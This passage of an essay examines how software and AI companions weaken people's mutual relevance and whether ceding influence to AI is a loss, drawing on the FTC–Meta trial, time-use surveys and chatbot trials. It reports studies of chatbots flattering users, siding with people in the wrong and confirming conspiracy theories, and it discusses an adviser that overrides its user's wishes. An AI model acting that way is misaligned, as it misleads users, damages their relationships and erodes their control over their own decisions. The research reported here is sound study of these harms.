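Software could also loosen the ties between people without changing what anyone wants. Suppose the bus driver has always liked an evening out with friends slightly more than an evening at home. If her phone makes staying in more entertaining, she'll go out less, even though her tastes haven't changed. Her friends then have a little less reason to go out.

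Mutual relevance is the degree to which people need, notice and affect one another in daily life. A rough test, similar to Restrepo's test for work, is to ask who would have to change their plans if a person vanished for a month. For the driver, these include her passengers, a colleague who swaps shifts with her, and her mother. Mutual relevance is itself a kind of influence, since people who need her have to take some account of what she wants. It also supports explicit control, because strikes and campaigns usually start among people who already know and trust one another.

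### Loneliness and time alone

How much people matter to one another is different from how lonely they are or how much time they spend alone. Loneliness is the distress of having fewer or poorer relationships than one wants. A woman who looks after a disabled son may be very lonely even though he needs her constantly. A signalman working by himself at night matters to everyone on the trains, while passengers wearing headphones on a full bus hardly affect one another.

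A retired man who spends his evenings talking to an AI companion, a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner, could be content and not lonely even if nobody relied on him. If he fell ill, it might be weeks before anyone noticed. Such cases are hard to detect because most research measures loneliness or hours of company, and people can become less lonely while mattering less to one another.

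Greater mutual relevance can leave people worse off. A wife who can't afford to leave a violent husband depends heavily on him, and villagers who notice everything about their neighbours can make life miserable for anyone unusual. Wages and pensions freed many people from relatives they would never have chosen to depend on. A fall in mutual relevance can therefore liberate people, and people disagree about whether it is a loss when those affected choose it.

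### Why other people are inconvenient and unsafe

Convenience means less effort, delay and coordination. Suppose the driver has to be at the hospital at six in the morning. If she wants a lift from her neighbour, she has to ask days ahead, he may say no, and she'll owe him a favour. A driverless taxi comes in four minutes, and she owes no one a favour afterwards. But the favour would have given her neighbour a reason to ask her to feed his cat in August. After she has taken taxis for a few years, they no longer know each other well enough to ask for help.

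Safety means less risk of rejection, conflict or harm. A friend may disagree, repeat a secret or stop calling, whereas a chatbot is available at any hour and doesn't get bored. In a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, people talked to an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed a computer controlled it were less afraid of revealing things about themselves than those who believed a person controlled it. It is reasonable to want this safety, since people do bully, gossip about and assault one another.

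Other people are not very convenient or safe to rely on because they have lives of their own, which is also much of why their attention is worth having. When a woman's friend comes to dinner, he gives up something else he could have done that evening, and when he tells her she was right to leave her husband, he could have said she was wrong.

In *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893), the French sociologist Émile Durkheim argued that people in simpler societies felt bound to one another because they were alike, while people in industrial societies were bound by their differences, which made them depend on one another. A baker and a doctor, for example, each need what the other provides. Durkheim considered this solidarity more important than the extra output that specialisation brings. If he was right, machines that replaced the baker and the doctor would remove a source of solidarity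 as well as their pay.

Durkheim also saw that dependence could fail to produce solidarity, as in the bitter labour disputes of his time. Online shopping is a modern example. A customer depends on the person who packs her parcel but doesn't notice him because she never sees him.

For *The Last Human Job* (2024), the sociologist Allison Pugh interviewed and observed therapists, teachers, chaplains and others who do what she calls connective labour, which means trying to understand another person and showing that person they are understood. She found that employers often constrain this work with scripts, checklists and data entry. A doctor who spends the appointment typing is easier to replace with a machine, because the patient is already getting little human attention. Pugh mostly studied people who do this work, so her research is better evidence of what they think they provide than of how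 much everyone else would miss it.

### Ten friends and an evening at home

A small model shows how one person's convenience can affect a whole group. Ten friends decide every Friday whether to meet in a bar. Each gets 1 unit of enjoyment for every other friend who is there. If an evening at home is worth h to someone, and she expects n others in the bar, she goes out when

n ≥ h.

Two of the friends value an evening at home at 9, and the other eight value it at 8, 7, 6 and so on down to 1. At first all ten go out, because each finds nine others in the bar.

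Then one of the two home-lovers gets a better video app, which raises the value of her evening at home to 9.5, so she stays in. The other nine friends each find only eight others at the bar. That isn't enough for the friend who needs nine, so he stays in the next Friday. The remaining eight each find seven others, and the friend who needs eight drops out. One more person stops coming each week, and on the tenth Friday the bar is empty.

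Each of the ten friends did what was best for themselves every week, yet their total enjoyment has fallen from 90 units to 54.5. The woman with the app has gained half a unit, while the enjoyment of her most sociable friend has dropped from 9 units to 1.

Deleting the app wouldn't bring the ten people back to the bar. Each would be happy to go out again if the others did, but anyone who went alone would find the bar empty, so they would have to arrange to return together.

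Whether the group collapses depends on how many others each friend needs. If each needed only five others, the rest would keep meeting after one dropped out. If the two most sociable friends needed only one other person each, they would keep meeting after everyone else had stopped. The sociologist Mark Granovetter made this point in 1978 with a similar model of riots, in which two nearly identical crowds can behave completely differently. Real friends can also talk to one another, and a fixed weekly game of football partly exists so that people don't decide afresh every Friday.

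Some evidence suggests that people get stuck in this way. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American students how much money they would want to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. If everyone else kept using the app, the average student wanted roughly $50. If nearly everyone at the university gave it up together, the average student would have paid for that to happen. The study was about apps rather than staying at home, but the problem has the same structure.

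For the model to describe what is happening to whole societies, four claims would have to hold:

1. When software offers something easier or safer than other people, many people take it.
2. The time and attention come out of their dealings with one another, instead of out of television or housework.
3. When some people withdraw, others find less reason to seek company.
4. People end up mattering less to one another, even if they feel no worse.

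### Friends' posts on Facebook and Instagram

An American competition case produced unusually detailed evidence on the first claim. In 2020, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, sued Meta, alleging that it had monopolised apps that people use to keep up with friends and family. Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta in November 2025. His *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) draws on internal documents that Meta would not normally publish. Meta had a reason to stress how little its users see of their friends' posts, because this helped it argue that it competes with TikTok and YouTube.

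| What the figure measures | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Americans' time on the app that goes to friends' content, early 2023 | 22% | 11% |
| The same, January 2025 | 17% | 7% |
| Share of posts in the main feed that are friends' posts | Under 15% | 5% |

The 2023 figures come from a chart shown at the trial and described in *Meta hypes AI friends as social media's future*. The last row counts posts instead of minutes and covers only the main feed. For Facebook, it includes only friends' original posts. Another internal document puts friends' share of Facebook's main feed at 25 per cent, possibly because it also counts things that friends reshared.

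The FTC has appealed the ruling. Drecksler (2026), in *Meta tells the appeals court the FTC's monopoly case fails*, reports that Meta cited figures of 15 and 5 per cent in the brief it filed that August. The ruling gave 17 and 7 per cent. The two pairs measure different things and both come from the 2025 trial, so the lower figures don't show that friends lost still more ground in a year.

People can spend a smaller share of their time on friends' posts without spending fewer minutes on them. Reels, Meta's short videos from strangers, raised the time people spent on Instagram by 48 per cent in the company's own experiment. If someone used to spend 100 minutes a week on Instagram, 11 of them on friends' posts, and her total rises to 148 minutes while her friends' share falls to 7 per cent, she still spends about 10 minutes on them. Lauren Feiner, who reported on the trial, writes that the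 FTC's economic expert also argued that friends' content was shrinking as a share but still very large in absolute terms. Some of the loss is real, though, because people with Reels spent less time on their Instagram feed than people without it, and slightly less on Stories, the posts that vanish after a day.

### What happened when people saw more of their friends

Users repeatedly told Meta in surveys that they wanted to see more from their friends. The *Federal Trade Commission's Post-Trial Findings of Fact* (2025) quotes several internal documents in which Meta's staff called the lack of friends' posts a "pain point". The FTC argued that Meta had ignored these users because it had no serious rival.

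In Meta's experiments, Facebook showed some people 20 per cent more content from friends and others 20 per cent less. The court found that time on the app was virtually unchanged in both groups. Fast Company Middle East reports that time fell when people saw more posts from friends, but given the court's finding, any effect was probably small. Tom Alison, the head of Facebook, testified that people who got more friend content visited less often, according to another of Feiner's reports.

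A different experiment increased how much people posted instead of how much Facebook showed. The 2021 presentation *Getting people to share more with their friends isn't always worthwhile* reports that people shared more original posts but spent less time on the app and made fewer daily visits. The FTC's lawyer suggested that people who had seen all their friends' news might leave, which would be bad for a company that sells advertising. Alison attributed the drop to friends' posts pushing out things people cared about more, such as posts from a support group.

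On Instagram, by contrast, experiments that boosted posts from friends and family increased the time people spent there and how much they interacted and posted, according to an internal document that the FTC cites.

Boasberg concluded that people's behaviour is a better guide than surveys to what they want, and that they want Reels. He had to decide whether Meta held a monopoly, and where people spend their time matters a lot for that question, but it is weaker evidence of what they value. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of two selves, people can spend longer on an app that is worth less to them. If the driver catches up with her friends in five minutes and then goes to see one of them, Facebook has served her friendships well, even though she spends half an hour less on it that evening. The experiments support the claim that people choose the easier entertainment, but they don't show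 that people would rather have fewer friends.

### Why people post less

Meta says it shows fewer friends' posts mainly because there are fewer to show. According to an internal Instagram presentation, the ranking algorithm was an unlikely cause, and the app was running out of posts from friends and family. On a given day, only about one in 20 active Facebook users puts an original post in the feed. On Instagram, about one in 30 or 40 does, although around one in seven posts a Story.

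The court accepted this explanation and gave several reasons for the change. Smartphone ownership among Americans rose from 35 per cent in 2011 to 91 per cent in 2024, which made group chats easy. Many people's Facebook friend lists filled up with people they had met once at a party or known at summer camp, and posting to hundreds of acquaintances came to seem odd. Faster phone networks and better AI also made it possible to show each user a stranger's video that was more interesting than a post about an old classmate's holiday.

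The FTC's account differs in saying that people who see more from their friends also post more, so Meta helped to reduce the supply of friends' posts by neglecting them. This is the same process as in the bar example, with posts in place of people. Much of the FTC's evidence for it is a correlation, and sociable people would both read and post more anyway. But one Facebook document listed friends' original posts as the main way to get people to post, and Instagram's experiments also suggest that seeing friends' posts has this effect. There is therefore some evidence from these apps for the third claim, that withdrawal spreads. *A friendless Facebook* reports Alison's testimony that a growing number of people join Facebook with no friends there.

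Private messaging is the strongest reason to doubt that any of this shows a decline in friendship. In 2018, Facebook users sent 63 messages for every post. That ratio overstates the importance of messaging, because a single "ok" counts as a message while one post may reach two hundred people. But a message usually goes to a particular person who is expected to reply, so it may do more to make people matter to one another than a photograph that two hundred people scroll past. If the driver has stopped posting pictures of her depot and now talks to six colleagues in a group chat, she probably matters more to those six, and less to the cousin who used to find out from Facebook how she was. The Meta figures are good evidence that people no longer see much of their acquaintances' lives, but they provide little evidence about close friendships.

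### Time with other people

Surveys of how people spend their days are better evidence on the second claim. In the American Time Use Survey, people describe what they did over one full day and who was with them. Viji Kannan and Peter Veazie found that Americans spent an average of 60 minutes a day with friends in 2003, 34 minutes in 2019 and 20 minutes in 2020, when the pandemic kept people apart. Time spent mainly on socialising and conversation has partly recovered since 2020, to about 35 minutes a day in 2024, compared with 47 in 2003. The sociologist Patrick Sharkey found that American adults spent an hour and 39 minutes more at home each day in 2022 than in 2003.

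The survey doesn't count phone contact as company, so it can record an hour in a group chat as an hour alone. It also can't show what caused the change.

Some of the decline began before recommender systems. In *Bowling Alone* (2000), the political scientist Robert Putnam reported that Americans entertained friends at home about 14 or 15 times a year in the late 1970s, but only eight times in the late 1990s. He guessed that television and other electronic entertainment explained perhaps a quarter of the wider decline in community life, and that younger generations replacing older ones explained about half. AI chatbots can't explain the fall between 2003 and 2019 either, because hardly anyone used them then. Ranked feeds are harder to rule out. The economist Bryce Ward noticed that time with friends held fairly steady until about 2013 and then dropped quickly, around the time most Americans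 were getting smartphones, though many other things changed in those years too.

The trend's early start is a good reason not to blame AI, but it does little to weaken the argument about convenience, since television also made it easier to stay in. Benjamin Olken tested television's effect on social life in Java, where mountains block the signal to some villages more than others. In villages that could receive more channels, people watched more television, took part in fewer community groups and trusted one another less.

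The most direct evidence comes from a 2018 experiment in which Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks. Leaving reduced political polarisation and freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent with friends and family and some watching television alone. The second claim is therefore partly true, since Facebook use had replaced both time with other people and time on other screens.

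People who lose only one app mostly turn to another. Closing one app doesn't get them to go out if their friends are all at home on their own phones. When TikTok briefly went offline in the United States in January 2025, Americans spent at least 58 per cent more time on Instagram and 10 to 12 per cent more on Facebook. *Key Excerpts* (Lima-Strong, 2025) quotes the court's finding that Facebook received the largest share of the time freed from TikTok.

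### Flattery and falling out

Even if chatbots take no time away from relationships, they might weaken them by making people less willing to mend a quarrel. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this in two stages, first measuring how often 11 AI models approved of what users had done. Across requests for advice, the models approved 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had voted that all these writers were in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time.

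The second stage consisted of three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved. In the third, 800 people remembered a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. On a seven-point scale, the people who got flattery rated themselves more "in the right" than the others, by about 1 point in the real conflicts and by about 1.5 and 2 points in the imagined ones. They were also less willing to apologise, change their behaviour or try to put things right, by 10 per cent in the real conflicts and by 21 and 28 per cent in the imagined ones. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received flattery.

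Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies as better and said they were more likely to go back to the chatbot that gave them. This is an example of the preference for safety. If someone has quarrelled with her sister, a friend may tell her to apologise, but a chatbot probably won't. The flattering replies in the study were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

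Cheng and colleagues compared approving replies with disapproving ones, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore don't show how much of the difference comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them sorry. The researchers measured what people intended to do after a single conversation, not whether anyone lost a friend. They raise the possibility that repeated use could displace human relationships, but don't claim that it does.

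Flattery had the same effect when participants believed that a person had written it. Friends who always take a person's side can do just as much harm, but they are rarer than flattering chatbots and not always available. A chatbot that asked how the sister felt might even help people make up, so the danger depends on how companies train their models rather than on whether people consult them.

### AI companions

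AI companions have eased loneliness in several trials. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that a short conversation with one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching videos. The benefit recurred with daily use over a week, apparently because people felt heard.

Chatbots do less well in longer comparisons with real people. At the University of British Columbia, Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues asked roughly 300 first-year students to spend two weeks either exchanging daily messages with a randomly chosen fellow student, doing the same with a supportive chatbot, or writing a short journal. Those who messaged a fellow student became less lonely, while those who messaged the chatbot did no better than those who kept a journal. Unlike a chatbot, a fellow student can become someone to have lunch with.

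The largest trial of everyday use is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type or to talk to one of two voices, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. The fourth claim predicts this pattern, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the chatbot caused it.

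People who used the chatbot most were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable than those who used it least. Isolation may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse, since the researchers didn't assign the amount of use and people who spend their evenings alone have more time to talk to a chatbot. The conditions they did assign, such as the type of conversation, had small and mixed effects. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but less dependent on the chatbot.

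How to interpret these trials depends on how loneliness affects people. The psychologist John Cacioppo compared it to hunger, a discomfort that drives people to look for what they lack. On this view, an AI companion could relieve the loneliness that would otherwise have led the retired man to join the chess club. But Cacioppo also found that chronic loneliness makes people wary and quick to expect rejection. A few weeks of safe conversation might help someone in that state to join. Companions could have either effect, depending on the person, and four weeks is too short to find out which is more common.

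The case for AI companions is strongest for people who have no company to lose. A housebound woman whose friends have died doesn't give up time with anyone by talking to a chatbot at night. Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 students who used the companion app Replika, and roughly three times as many said it had encouraged their human relationships as said it had displaced them. The students had chosen the app and kept using it, so they were likely to think well of it, but their answers count against the idea that companions always isolate people.

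Pugh has often heard people defend such machines as better than nothing. She worries about who decides that the alternative is nothing. If a council can give a housebound woman a chatbot for a few pounds a month, it may cancel her weekly visitor, and she would lose that human company even if the chatbot made her less lonely the rest of the week.

AI companions are also no longer used only by isolated people. Cheng and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they had talked to an AI instead of a person about something serious, and nearly half of adults under 30 had asked one for relationship advice. When a teenager takes a problem to a chatbot instead of a friend, the friend loses the chance to help, and teenage friendships consist largely of such conversations. No trial has yet followed a whole group of friends to see whether those who don't use chatbots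 lose company when the others use them.

### Rules for companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for responding when a user expresses thoughts of suicide. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a person, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours in a long one. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires a suicide procedure, and companies must disclose that the companion is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user every three hours to take a break and take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. People harmed by a violation can sue. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required that users be told when they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious.

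Some companies have gone further than the law requires. Character.AI, one of the largest providers of AI companions, stopped open-ended conversations for users under 18 in November 2025, after several families sued it over harm to their children.

These rules deal with the most urgent problems, which are deception, suicide and the protection of children. They would do little to stop people from mattering less to one another. Participants in Fang's trial used the chatbot for about five minutes a day on average, and even someone who talked to a companion for two hours every evening would never reach the three-hour reminder. Telling users that they are talking to a machine may not help much either. People in Cheng's experiments trusted a reply less when they thought a machine had written it, but the reply influenced them just as much.

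An early version of the California bill would have required companies to take steps against unpredictable rewards, which slot machines use to keep people playing. Legislators removed that provision before the bill passed. Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 addressed the problem more directly by forbidding companies to make replacing social interaction a design goal. But a company can replace a good deal of social interaction without meaning to if it keeps whichever version of its chatbot people use most.

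Regulators could ask companies to show how their products affect users, instead of what they intend. A company could offer a randomly chosen half of its new users an AI companion that ends the conversation after twenty minutes, then ask both halves six months later how often they had seen their friends and whether anyone had asked them for help. The laws in New York and California don't require such a test.

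## Whether giving up influence by choice is a loss

If such a test showed that an AI companion left people with fewer friends, the company could answer that its customers are adults and prefer the companion. Companies can give the same answer wherever people hand something over because it is easier. Suppose the bus driver lets software pick her news, then manage her savings, and finally tell her how to vote. She likes the results, and so do her neighbours, who do the same. Between them they have given up most of their influence, though nobody took it from them. It isn't obvious who has wronged her, if anyone, or what she has lost. People give four main answers:

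1. She wasn't free. Someone deceived or threatened her, or closed off every decent alternative, like a welfare office that accepts claims only through its own AI.
2. She was free, but other people's choices had spoiled the alternative. If every other applicant for a job sends a flawless letter written by AI, she can hardly afford to write her own.
3. She did what she wanted, but the system she gave way to had produced the want, as a feed might.
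4. She was free, and she has lost nothing worth keeping. Few people would miss doing their own tax returns.

A decision can fit several of these cases, but the remedies differ. Someone who was deceived needs the truth, while someone pressured by other people's choices needs an agreement with them. Someone whose wants came from a feed may need a different feed. If someone has lost nothing, others should leave her alone. Kulveit and colleagues' argument relies mainly on the pressure of other people's choices, since they expect decision-makers who resist replacing people to lose their places to those who don't.

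### Tocqueville's guardians and Forster's Machine

In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), Alexis de Tocqueville described a despotism that he thought democracies in particular had to fear. Under it, a vast, mild power looks after people's pleasures and security and keeps them in permanent childhood. It rarely forces anyone to do anything, but its many small rules wear down people's initiative. They still hold elections, and they console themselves that they chose their own guardians.

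It is hard to deny that these citizens are free on election day. Tocqueville's better objection is that people who have given up running their own affairs will be bad at choosing who runs them. That would be a loss even to someone who cared only about results. But this prediction may be wrong, because people who couldn't run a hospital can still vote out a government whose hospitals are filthy.

E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) seems to describe a similar bargain, but it is a poor guide to a society that people are free to leave. Everyone in the story lives alone in an underground cell, where the Machine supplies food, music and conversation at the press of a button. Vashti is content there. When her son Kuno climbs to the surface without permission, the authorities threaten to expel him there permanently, which they expect to kill him. They also kill babies who look too strong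 for life in a cell. So Vashti can't safely leave, and her upbringing has taught her not to want to.

At the end of Forster's story, the Machine breaks down, nobody knows how to mend it, and everyone inside dies. A Machine that never fails and that people enter willingly is a harder case, because the deaths in the story could be blamed on a lack of good engineers. Cosmos Institute's *The Machine Stops*, an essay that applies Forster and Tocqueville to AI, points out that Forster's story doesn't explain how people came to live underground. Even if the first generation chose freely, it also chose for Vashti, who never had the skills or companions she needed to live differently.

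### Machines that live people's lives for them

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. They would feel as though they were writing a great novel or making a friend, and every two years they would come out briefly to choose their experiences for the next two. Nozick thought people should refuse to plug in, because they want to do things, not just feel as though they have done them. He set aside the question of who would service the machines if everyone plugged in, but under maximal automation other machines would do it.

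People's refusal to enter Nozick's experience machine may be weaker evidence than he supposed. Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that their present lives were already a simulation. When he told them nothing about the real life they would return to, about half chose to stay. Some of the reluctance to enter the machine may therefore be reluctance to change, which would also discourage people from taking back decisions once they were used to handing them over.

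Nozick also imagined a "result machine", which brings about in the real world whatever its owner would have achieved. This is closer to what AI offers, because the novel would exist and other people could read it. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) gives a small real example, in which a friend asked Claude to improve the fastest known computer-planned route through the game *Pokémon Blue*. The friend had never tried to play the game at speed, but had a world record after a couple of days of prompting. If Claude had found a new antibiotic, hardly anyone would care who had done the work. But people take up speedrunning largely for its own sake, so the record gives the friend only part of what a speedrunner wants.

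### Wants that adapt

People form adaptive preferences because their options are limited, usually without noticing. The philosopher Jon Elster explained them in *Sour Grapes* (1983) with the fable of a fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen cited a survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with only 2.5 per cent of the widows, although widows were among the most deprived people in India. If the bus driver keeps losing appeals to an automated tribunal, she may decide that she never cared much about her benefits. Her contentment would then be poor evidence that the tribunal served her well.

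The idea helps only partly, because adapting is often sensible. A dancer who injures her knee may come to love teaching, and it would be wrong to call that love false. Convenience also usually adds an option instead of taking one away. Someone who stops cooking because good meals arrive at the door could still cook, whereas the fox couldn't reach the grapes. The idea fits his children better if they grow up in a flat without a kitchen, because they can't choose to cook there.

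One could offer people the lost option again and see whether they take it. But a fair offer may also have to include help relearning how to use that option, since a man who hasn't cooked for twenty years might turn down a kitchen only because he has forgotten how to cook.

Another approach is to ask people what they would like to want. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) call these preferences about preferences "meta-preferences". Someone can enjoy a film and wish he didn't, or dislike exercise and wish he liked it. Knowing people's meta-preferences helps distinguish changes in taste that look identical in a viewing record. A listener who has learned to love jazz may be delighted by the change, while the driver may wish she had never acquired her taste for accident videos. Carroll and colleagues'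 penalty for shifting people's preferences would discourage both changes.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask permission before showing something likely to change a user's tastes, much as film classifications warn viewers. They accept that a system could get round this by changing users' meta-preferences, their preferences about what to want, though these are usually more stable. Meta-preferences are also not always a better guide than the wants themselves. A gay man whose parents taught him to be ashamed may wish that he didn't desire men, a wish imposed by his upbringing. Vashti's case is the opposite, because she likes her cell and is glad that she likes it. Asking about meta-preferences can show that people are at odds with themselves, but it would miss influence so thorough that they approve of the result.

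### Students who would pay for everyone to leave

When other people's choices have made the alternative worse, researchers can sometimes measure the harm in money. In the summer of 2023, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues did this for the American students who would have paid for everyone to give up TikTok or Instagram together. They reported the results in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), which the *American Economic Review* published in 2025.

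Each student named a price for deactivating only their own account, and a computer then drew an offer at random. A student who had asked for less than the offer could receive the full offer, so nobody gained by exaggerating. The researchers then asked the same question about a mass deactivation at the student's university, which they said they would carry out if they could recruit two thirds of the students there. Finally, they asked each student to choose for all participants, including herself.

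| What the student decides | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To leave alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| To leave when the researchers are also paying others to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| To have all participating students leave, including herself | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Sixty per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users would have paid to get everyone off the app. By the study's measure, a student with a TikTok account is on average $24 worse off than if nobody had one. If she alone gave up her account, she would be another $55 worse off, or $79 in all, so she keeps an app she would rather nobody had. When the researchers asked why, students most often cited fear of missing out.

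A dislike of phones or technology companies can't easily explain these results, because people put a large positive value on everyone keeping map apps, which isolate non-users much less than TikTok and Instagram do. But the results come from only 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. About half of the people who started the surveys and used the apps agreed to join the deactivation study, and they may have disliked the apps more than those who refused. Among Instagram users who refused, 39 per cent still said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57 per cent of those who agreed.

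The study is good evidence that people are not always glad of what they freely choose. It also shows that some are, since 40 per cent of the TikTok users were not willing to pay for everyone to leave. Nobody has run the same experiment on AI advisers or automated management. A useful one would measure how many office workers who use AI to keep up with their colleagues would pay for the whole office to stop.

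### When deferring to a chatbot disempowers someone

People who hand decisions to a chatbot may also lose touch with the facts or with their own values. Sharma and colleagues rated conversations with Claude for three problems: inaccurate beliefs about reality, value judgements that aren't true to the person's own values, and actions that go against those values. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person has any of these problems.

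Suppose a woman is deciding whether to support a housing scheme that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could wrongly tell her that the forest is scrubland. It could pressure her into putting jobs before wildlife, although she cares more about wildlife. Or it could misstate her view in a letter it writes to the council for her.

Deference doesn't count as disempowerment under this definition. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice understands her illness and gets what she wants, though she would be in trouble if the doctor were dishonest. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself either. Someone who navigates by satellite instead of by the stars still gets where she meant to go.

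The 1.5 million rated conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. About one in 1,300 (0.076 per cent) had severe potential for false beliefs. Severe potential for each of the other two problems was rarer, but still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development.

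The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed. In 0.018 per cent, they had acted in a way that didn't reflect their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then regretted it at once and wrote things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since few people go back to a chatbot to say they regret its advice.

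Users' ratings show that approval proves little. In the separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with potential for harm got more approval than average, and so did those in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. Approval was well below average where users had acted against their own values, probably because they had noticed that something was wrong. Sharma and colleagues allow that the high ratings may instead reflect a lasting wish to defer.

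An AI model did the rating, and its errors matter because the events are so rare. Its ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale had only four levels. Two of the four named researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the results may not hold for other companies' assistants. Still, the low rates are evidence against the idea that people usually lose their judgement when they ask a chatbot for help.

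### An adviser that is always right

Suppose the bus driver has an adviser far better than any chatbot of 2025. For a year she ignores some of its advice as a test, and regrets it every time. After that she follows its advice in everything, from what to eat to whom to vote for. No one pressures her, and she believes nothing false about the adviser.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that people would often be right to give up influence to AI. Davidson calls human beings selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and says an AI that shared their goals could handle complicated problems much better. Handing decisions to it could increase people's "effective control", and refusing to do so might be a grave mistake. Davidson expects that people will one day seem about as fit to make big decisions as a ten-year-old does now. On this view, decisions should be judged by whether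 they are good for people, or are what people would have wanted.

A simple measure shows how someone can gain control by doing less. Suppose the driver faces many choices between two options, A and B, and let

control = P(she gets A when she wants A) − P(she gets A when she wants B).

If she gets what she wants 70 per cent of the time on her own, her control is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If a faithful adviser gets her what she wants 95 per cent of the time, her control rises to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Human influence includes the effect of what people want as well as what they do, so the adviser has made her more influential.

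If the adviser instead gives her whatever it considers best for her, regardless of what she says, her control falls to zero, even if she has never been healthier. Both advisers meet Davidson's standard, because it counts decisions that are good for people as well as decisions they would have wanted, but only the faithful adviser increases her control.

Even the faithful adviser's score can be misleading, because she could still score 0.9 if the adviser had taught her to want A every time. The score also doesn't measure what she could do if the adviser's behaviour changed. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind whenever he liked. Davidson would reply that his argument is about AI that people have good reason to trust. But somebody has to keep checking that the trust is deserved, and people who had followed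 an adviser for decades might no longer know how to check.

Some people think that having a say is worth something even when it doesn't improve the result. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz found in a laboratory experiment that most people would accept a somewhat worse gamble to make a decision themselves instead of delegating it. This shows that people like to decide, at least when the sums are small, but it isn't a reason to protect the influence of someone who doesn't enjoy deciding.

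A better argument is that some acts have value only because a particular person decided on them. If the driver's adviser writes her apology to her sister and tells her when to send it, her sister may be touched by remorse the driver never felt. Votes are partly like this. People who lack the vote resent being excluded even when the government treats them well, because it marks them as inferior to those who can vote. This point is weaker if everyone defers to the same machine, since nobody then ranks below anyone else, but it applies again if a few people can give the machine instructions that everyone else has to follow.

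Groups can also lose influence without much cause for regret. Europe's aristocrats lost most of their power as their countries industrialised, yet many of their descendants live well and few people want to restore that power. But it passed largely to other people, who had as good a claim to it. Whether AI systems could have such a claim depends on whether they have interests that matter morally, which is a separate dispute.

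### The dispute of November 2026

The leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about these questions in late November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees agreed among themselves that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also quoted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but that in many cases they would want to stay in charge, even if they decided less well. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

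Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) explains that Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he would reject even if it were more efficient. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its original report. Castro suggests that the leaders may differ less in practice than in rhetoric, since Sam Altman of OpenAI had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

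According to Mills, supporters of handing over decisions often cite self-driving cars. They argue that if statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, it is reasonable for people to drive less, or not at all. This argument works for driving because safety is easy to measure in deaths per kilometre, bad drivers kill other people as well as themselves, and passengers still choose where to go. It doesn't apply to government, because people disagree about what government should aim for and have no agreed measure of who is right.

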